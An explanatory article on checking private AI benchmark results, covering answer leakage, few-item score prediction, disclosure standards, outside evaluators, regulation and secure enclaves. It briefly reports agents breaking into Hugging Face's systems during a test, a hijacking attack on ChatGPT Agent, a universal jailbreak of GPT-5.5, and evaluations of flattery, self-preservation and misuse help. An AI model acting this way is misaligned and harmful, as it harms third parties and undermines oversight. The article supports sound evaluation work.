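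Publishing the option each model chose can reveal the correct answers. This does little harm if nobody outside knows the questions, but it defeats the purpose of a benchmark that publishes its questions and hides only the answers. The owner can avoid the problem by publishing only whether each answer was right or wrong, or by shuffling the options separately for each model and keeping the order secret. But shuffling also prevents outsiders from seeing when several strong models agree on an answer that the key marks as wrong.

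Hashes cause a similar problem if a tester uses them as item identifiers in place of random codes. A hash always gives the same code for the same text, so if some of the items are public, anyone can hash the public questions and look for the same codes in the release. A laptop can hash all 14,000 or so MMLU questions in under a second.

A hash of a question combined with its answer can reveal the answer. If the question is public and has four options, an outsider who knows the format can hash it with each option and see which hash matches. Every Eval Ever has an optional field for this kind of hash, so testers who hide their answer keys should leave it empty or add a salt, which is a random string attached to the text before hashing. The salt must stay secret, because anyone who knows it can test each option in the same way. Two labs that want to find their shared items can use the same secret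 salt and compare hashes privately.

Random codes have no such weakness, but the scores themselves can identify an item. Someone who has tested the same 20 models on a public benchmark can compare their results for each question with the released results for each code. Twenty models can produce over a million patterns of right and wrong answers, so an unusual pattern may have only one plausible match. Items that every model solved are much harder to identify. This kind of matching can't reveal a question that has never been public. Owners should also put the codes in random order, since the original order may show which items belong to which subject. They should keep each item's code unchanged in later releases so that outsiders can compare new models with old ones.

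### When even the matrix is too much

Paired counts are enough for the paired test described earlier, and they reveal nothing about single items. Their main drawback is that the owner has to publish a separate set for each pair of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and an outsider who wants to compare an unlisted pair must ask the owner.

Fitted item parameters are more useful for testing new models, if the items are available. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty and discrimination of public items from the results of 102 models. With those estimates, anyone can run a new model on some of the items and calculate its ability without seeing other models' answers.

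The parameters also helped to avoid faulty questions. Hofmann and colleagues chose the most informative items for each model, which rarely include items with low discrimination. A test of 100 MMLU items chosen this way contained 0.01 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.75 in a random sample. The approach fails for a model much stronger than the original 102 models, because items that none of them solved all get the same maximum difficulty. The parameters therefore can't distinguish hard items from nearly impossible ones.

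If the items stay private, their parameters show only how the expected total score rises with ability. An outsider can't give the items to a new model, so they can't predict its score from the parameters alone.

Total scores with standard errors are the least an owner can publish responsibly. They support only the weaker comparison that treats two models' scores as independent samples.

### Can 16 questions predict a hundred tests?

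If models' results are closely related across benchmarks, an outsider might predict a private score from a few public questions. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such predictions work. The researchers built a dataset, WILD, of 65 models' answers to 109,564 items from 163 tasks, such as one MMLU subject or one type of logic puzzle. Every model ran in the same framework.

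The researchers fitted their statistical model to the complete results of 55 language models to estimate each one's general ability, a few narrower abilities and the parameters of every item. They treated the other ten language models as new. For each new model, the program picked one item at a time based on the model's earlier answers, and predicted the model's scores on 112 tasks from which it had answered no items. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the models.

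After 16 items, the predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. After 128 items, the error was still roughly 5 to 6 points, based on a reported limit of under 6%. Part of the error is unavoidable, because the researchers measured each true score on only 128 items. Even someone who knew a model's exact chance of success would miss a measured score of around 50% by about 3.5 points on average.

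Krumdick and colleagues also reduced the tokens needed to reach an average error of 7 points, from 141,000 to about 22,000, by preferring items with short questions and answers. Choosing items by length alone worked much worse, because many of the shortest items provided little information about ability.

This is encouraging for small public anchor sets. An owner could choose public items that predict the private score well, run many models on both, and publish the results. Outsiders could then run a new model on the public items and estimate its private score. But the 16 items in WILD were different for each model, so the owner would need to publish a larger pool. The predictions also relied on 55 models' full results on the tasks being predicted, which is far more data than outsiders would get from published totals for five anchor models.

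A fixed set can do better when its items come from the benchmarks it has to predict. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) used right and wrong marks from more than 5,000 models to reduce six benchmarks from 28,632 items to 858. The short version reproduced the six scores with a typical error of 1.24 points. The paper also includes a second version that shares no items with the first, for people who test the same model repeatedly and might otherwise adapt it to the questions. An owner could publish one short version and keep the other private.

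Total scores from other benchmarks can help too. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a newly released model's results using only data from older models and a few of the new model's own scores. The typical error was 9.20 points with one score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The pooled error counts the revealed scores as perfect predictions, so part of this drop would occur even if the other predictions got no better. Still, a few results from the new model helped more than adding more old models.

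### Why an unusual model needs its own test

Any two models that give the same answers to the same 16 questions get the same prediction. If one of them has had extra training in virology but none of the 16 questions involves biology, both would still get the same predicted score on a private virology benchmark, and the prediction would miss the ability the benchmark is meant to detect.

A mild example in WILD is Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, whose scores were the hardest to predict from 16 items. With 16 items, Krumdick and colleagues predicted them much more accurately using a statistical model with several abilities than using one with a single ability.

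New models can also differ from old ones as a group. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) compares several ways of choosing which benchmarks to run. After adjusting for a general shift in scores, it found that every method predicted scores on HELM Lite, a smaller set of HELM tests, less accurately for new models than for randomly chosen ones. This matters because outsiders usually want predictions for new models.

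The evidence from WILD is also limited to short tasks with right or wrong answers. Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different amounts of reasoning on 16 tasks, using eight to predict the other eight, and saw no significant loss of accuracy. A test of one model on eight predicted tasks is weak support for using the method on today's agents.

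Prediction is more useful for deciding which results to examine. If a model scores 20 points above its predicted score on a private benchmark, it may have a special skill, it may have seen the items, or the grader may have made mistakes. The benchmark's owner should then read the transcripts. A 4-point difference is weak evidence of any of these when the average prediction error is nearly 7 points.

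### A minimum disclosure for a private benchmark

A benchmark's owner can give readers enough to interpret a score without releasing any live item, answer or transcript. The example below uses an invented benchmark of 400 chemistry questions with four options each.

| What to publish | Invented example | What it tells an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Contents and samples | 400 questions written in 2026, with 15 samples that are not in the test | What kind of knowledge the test requires |
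| Review | Two chemists checked every item, corrected 22 and replaced 9 | How carefully the owner looked for errors |
| Procedure | Snapshot, date, harness version, prompt template, scoring rule, tools and token limit | Whether another result used similar conditions |
| Access to the items | One developer paid for the benchmark and saw 50 questions | Whether a competitor had an advantage |
| New model's result | 272 correct (68.0%, standard error 2.3 points), from the only run, with two failed requests counted as wrong | How precise the score is and whether the owner chose among runs |
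| Public anchor models | 31%, 44%, 52%, 60% and 71% for five named snapshots, tested under the same conditions | How hard the benchmark is for familiar models |
| Paired counts with each anchor | Against the 60% anchor: both right 215, only the new model right 57, only the anchor right 25, both wrong 103 | Whether a lead is larger than chance would explain |
| Leaks during the run | No web access, and no hidden answers in the files the model could open | Whether the model could have looked up the answers |
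| Withheld material | Items and transcripts, until the test retires in January 2029 | What the owner is keeping back, and for how long |

The five anchor scores do the most to make the 68% meaningful, because without them a reader can't tell whether the test was easy or hard. The new model clearly falls near the top of a familiar group, and the paired counts put it 3.6 standard errors above the 60% anchor. The owner should choose the anchors by the criteria for a long-lasting set described earlier, and include some open-weight models so that outsiders can run them on other tests. Five anchors are enough for a rough position on another scale, but too few for the kind of prediction that WILD makes possible.

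Readers can also use the anchors to question the benchmark. If a model that does well on every public chemistry test comes last among the anchors, the private test may measure something unusual, or its answer key or harness may be faulty. Readers can't tell which, but they can ask the benchmark's owner to investigate.

The entry on leaks is necessary because keeping a test set private prevents only some kinds of contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds and argue that a private test set stops only the direct kind. Another kind arises during the test, for example when an agent finds an answer online. It can affect one run and not the next, so they want testers to record it with each score.

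Owners should state such facts instead of grading the benchmark's contamination risk, because "no web access" leaves less room for interpretation than "low risk". When Angulo and colleagues measured how consistently people applied their scheme to 29 documents, the median agreement was 0.21, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Most owners can go beyond this minimum by adding a score matrix with random codes. Copyright rarely prevents the release of scores, though a contract may. The main exception is a benchmark that accepts repeated submissions from developers, who could use item-level marks to work out the answers. Its owner can still publish the matrix for the anchor models, which lets outsiders look for suspect items without giving developers marks on their own submissions.

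## Who can check a result when the records stay private?

A benchmark owner can publish everything in that minimum disclosure and still mislead readers. In the chemistry example, no outsider can confirm that the 68% came from the only run, or that two chemists checked every item. Someone other than the owner has to check the records, and the table compares four ways to arrange that.

| Arrangement | What the checker sees | Who controls publication | What the public must trust |
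|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test or rerun | The model through an interface, plus the checker's own items and records | The checker, but the developer may have a say before release | That the tested version is the one on sale, and that the checker tested it fairly |
| Government institute | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards | The institute, within its agreement with the developer | The institute's skill and its freedom from political pressure |
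| Labs testing each other | A rival's public models, with some safeguards off | Each lab, for its own findings | That the rivals were neither too harsh nor too lenient |
| Evaluators inside a lab | Internal records, unreleased models and staff, as far as the contract allows | The evaluator, subject to redactions or approval | That the lab did not hide relevant records |

### Tests before release

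Anthropic let METR and Epoch AI test Claude Mythos Preview before its release in April 2026. In the system card, Anthropic writes that it used their findings in its risk assessment. The card includes no scores from either organisation and doesn't describe their tests, so its readers can't tell whether the findings confirmed Anthropic's results. In May, METR added an early version of the model to its public time-horizon chart, with an estimate of at least 16 hours.

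Anthropic describes one outside test in more detail, without naming the testers. They gave an early snapshot of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning task with five key insights to rediscover. It found four, and Claude Opus 4.6 found two. Judging from a simplified version of the task, an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test the same four. The testers had little time, so the model might have done better with more, but the task also gave clearer and faster feedback than most AI research does. Outsiders can't repeat the test because they have neither the task nor the snapshot.

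Tests like these usually use the tester's own items. They can support or undermine a developer's claim about what a model can do, but checking the developer's score would require rerunning the evaluation on the developer's items or examining the original records.

Developers can also let outsiders check their methods. METR reviewed the method behind OpenAI's risk experiments on gpt-oss and published its recommendations along with OpenAI's response. METR has also published summaries of its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

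Outside evaluation under confidentiality is not necessarily an audit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots that took place under confidentiality agreements and did not provide meaningful oversight.

### Government institutes

OpenAI has voluntary agreements with CAISI and with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed. It combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time.

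Early access doesn't guarantee enough time to test the version that is released. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way to bypass its safeguards on any forbidden cybersecurity request. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI was unable to verify the final configuration. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's account of whether the released version's safeguards work.

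When several institutes test the same model, readers can also see how much the results depend on the tester. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the International Network's first joint exercise. All three tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, languages other than English, and whether its answers stuck to a supplied text. According to the US government's fact sheet, minor differences in method and in how the model had been optimised to run could affect the results. The fact sheet gave no figure for how closely the institutes agreed.

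A second exercise, in early 2025, tested two open-weight models in ten languages. The institutes used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on topics such as privacy and violent crime, and compared judge models' grades with those of human annotators. Because a translated prompt isn't the same item as the original, the exercise could reveal weak safeguards in particular languages but not whether two institutes would give a model the same score on the same test.

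To measure that, two institutes would have to run the same open-weight model on the same items, each with its own setup, and publish both sets of item scores. Readers could then compare the agreement between the two sets with the agreement expected from random sampling alone, as Batzner and colleagues did for WikiFact.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house tests on each other's public models, and in August they published their findings in parallel. The tests mostly measured how the models tend to behave rather than how capable they are. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half, which covered flattery, self-preservation, whistleblowing and willingness to help with misuse. Some safeguards outside the models were turned off during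 the tests. Overall, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse.

When OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for invented facts, the models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. They made few false statements partly because they declined so often, so a single accuracy score would have hidden much of the difference between the two companies' models.

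The labs didn't check any published scores in the exchange, because each used its own tests. But each lab also ran those tests on its own models, so the two sets of results share several anchor models. Those anchors are of limited use for linking the results, since a test of flattery and a test of invented facts measure different things.

A rival lab has the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. It also has a reason to be lenient, because the other lab is testing its models at the same time. This exchange was limited to public models, so it couldn't reveal problems in versions the labs use only internally.

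### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Internal versions matter because problems can appear long before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this problem because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

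In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess.

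METR followed on 15 October. Six of its staff now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute those redactions in public without revealing the redacted text.

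Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three levels, and at the lowest an evaluator does a narrow investigation and needs approval to publish. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Readers therefore need to know an "embedded" evaluator's level of access before they treat its silence as good news.

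### Evaluators inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results). Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The table compares Apollo's and Transluce's terms at OpenAI with METR's terms at Anthropic.

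| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Six staff | Six staff for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two public reports | Transluce writes the report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
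| Redactions | Narrow, and open to public dispute | Allowed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Allowed for non-public information, and Transluce can say if they affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report.

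The transcripts bear most directly on item-level records. An evaluator with the records of earlier test runs can see whether the lab reported its best run or a typical one, which no outside rerun can show. But the four agreements focus on alignment and safeguards, and none was set up to check OpenAI's published benchmark scores. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi adds that none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

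Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can also report when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments, which it expects to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

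Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) or wrote publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's AI safety pilot. Apollo may therefore be unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so.

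Even generous access to records is of little use without time to read them. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack on site for six days in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes them admitting that the volume of material forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, and that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's.

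### What the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI made these arrangements voluntarily. The EU has binding rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones. The AI Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them and document adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The European Commission may also evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

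The Act requires developers to document their evaluation methods and results, but its list of documents doesn't mention item-level records. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice. Under the Code, they should also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in a report to the Commission's AI Office, and supply more on request.

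A regulator can learn from five samples what a test looks like, but not whether the score is right. If 10% of a benchmark's items were faulty, five random samples would include at least one faulty item only 41% of the time. The AI Office would have to ask for far more samples to check the score, and the public still wouldn't see any of them.

The Code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice, and that evaluators often get limited access, little information and too little time. They propose a common scale with three levels of access. Without a common scale, a developer could describe a few days with a chat interface as appropriate access.

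California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to state how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing the catastrophic risks of a new frontier model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The law also doesn't require developers to release item-level records.

### Fixing the test set in advance

Some mathematical checks can reduce the need for trust. They suit private tests because the developer needs to protect its weights and the benchmark's owner needs to protect its items. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation has to protect both, and explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to do it. ARC Prize's dispute with Anthropic over Fable 5 arose from this problem of mutual privacy.

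The easiest tool to use is a cryptographic commitment, which lets an owner prove later that a test set hasn't changed. The owner of the 400 chemistry questions could add a secret random salt to each question and its answer, then hash the result. The next step is to combine the 400 hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until a single code remains. The owner publishes that code before the run. Changing one word of one question would change the code, but nobody can work out the questions from it.

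After the run, the owner can reveal a single question to an auditor, along with its salt and about nine intermediate hashes, and keep the other 399 questions secret. The auditor recalculates the published code from the question, salt and hashes, and a match proves that the question was in the original set.

An auditor can use this to look for substitutions. Suppose the owner replaced 20 of the 400 questions before the run with ones that suited the model. If the auditor picks 50 of the original questions at random and compares them with the prompts in the run's records, the chance of finding at least one substitution is about 94%. This check works only if the records are genuine, and the owner could have forged those too.

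### Running a test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave addresses the forgery problem. It is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. A private test could run in one as follows:

1. The developer and the benchmark's owner inspect the harness and agree on one version of its code.
2. The processor loads that code into the enclave, hashes it, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed statement is called an attestation.
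3. Both parties check the attestation. The developer then sends the enclave a key to the encrypted weights, and the owner sends a key to the encrypted items.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the score, with a signed statement that includes hashes of the code, weights and items.

If the test set's owner published a commitment to it beforehand, readers can confirm that the score came from that test set and the agreed code, without the developer ever seeing the items or the owner seeing the weights.

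Researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype of this kind in 2025 and used it to run standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1. The computing overhead need not be high. In 2024 tests of Nvidia's H100 processor, the protected mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. The larger obstacle is probably persuading a developer to load its most valuable weights into a system that another party helped to design.

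Enclaves also shift trust to the chip manufacturer and to whoever has the machine. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from enclaves on recent Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a lab would have if it hosted the test, so it would be safer to run the test in a neutral data centre.

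Even a perfect enclave would not detect a wrong answer key, so the uncorrected version of FrontierMath would have passed every check described here. An attestation also can't rule out that the developer trained on the items or ran the test several times elsewhere. It identifies the tested weights, but customers can't tell whether they are using the same ones unless the public service provides attestations too. An agent that needs the open web can't work in a sealed environment, so the method suits question-and-answer tests best.

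### Does a trusted checker only move the problem?

A sceptic could object that these checkers don't remove the need for trust. Readers who can't see the records have to trust METR or CAISI instead of the lab, and they can't check those organisations' work either. The lab may have chosen the checker, paid for its work or decided what it could see.

The objection holds for endorsements, because when a checker with limited access reports no problems, readers can't tell whether there were none or whether the lab kept them out of view. The objection is weaker when a checker publicly disagrees with the lab, since a checker that wanted to please the lab would have little reason to disagree.

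METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Anthropic's models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated AI research. METR saw five passages that the public version left out, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim. METR (2026) also published the original review, with an appendix on what had changed between the two. The public can therefore read an outside assessment by reviewers who saw the five unpublished passages.

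Using several checkers should help, and OpenAI plans to work with more than one, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But it helps less if the checkers tend to miss the same problems. Suppose each of three checkers has a 30% chance of missing a misleading result. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. Now suppose that for 20% of misleading results, the evidence is in files that the lab shows to nobody, and that each checker independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each checker still misses 30% overall, but all three miss the same result about 20% of the time, and adding more checkers would barely change that figure.

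OpenAI's four assessors share this weakness, because OpenAI decides what each can see. They also have mostly different tasks, so they can't confirm each other's findings the way three reruns of one test could. If Transluce finds OpenAI's alignment tests sound, readers still learn little about whether METR missed something in the training run.

Evaluators can also share a weakness if they depend on labs for money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it doesn't have to rely on fees from the labs it assesses. An evaluator that the lab pays directly, such as Faculty, has more to lose from an unwelcome report.

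Two checkers would reduce the need for trust most if they had separate funding, examined the same claim and could each choose which records to open. For a disputed benchmark score, one could rerun the test while the other recalculated the score from the lab's original records. An error in the records or the rerun would then affect only one of the two results.
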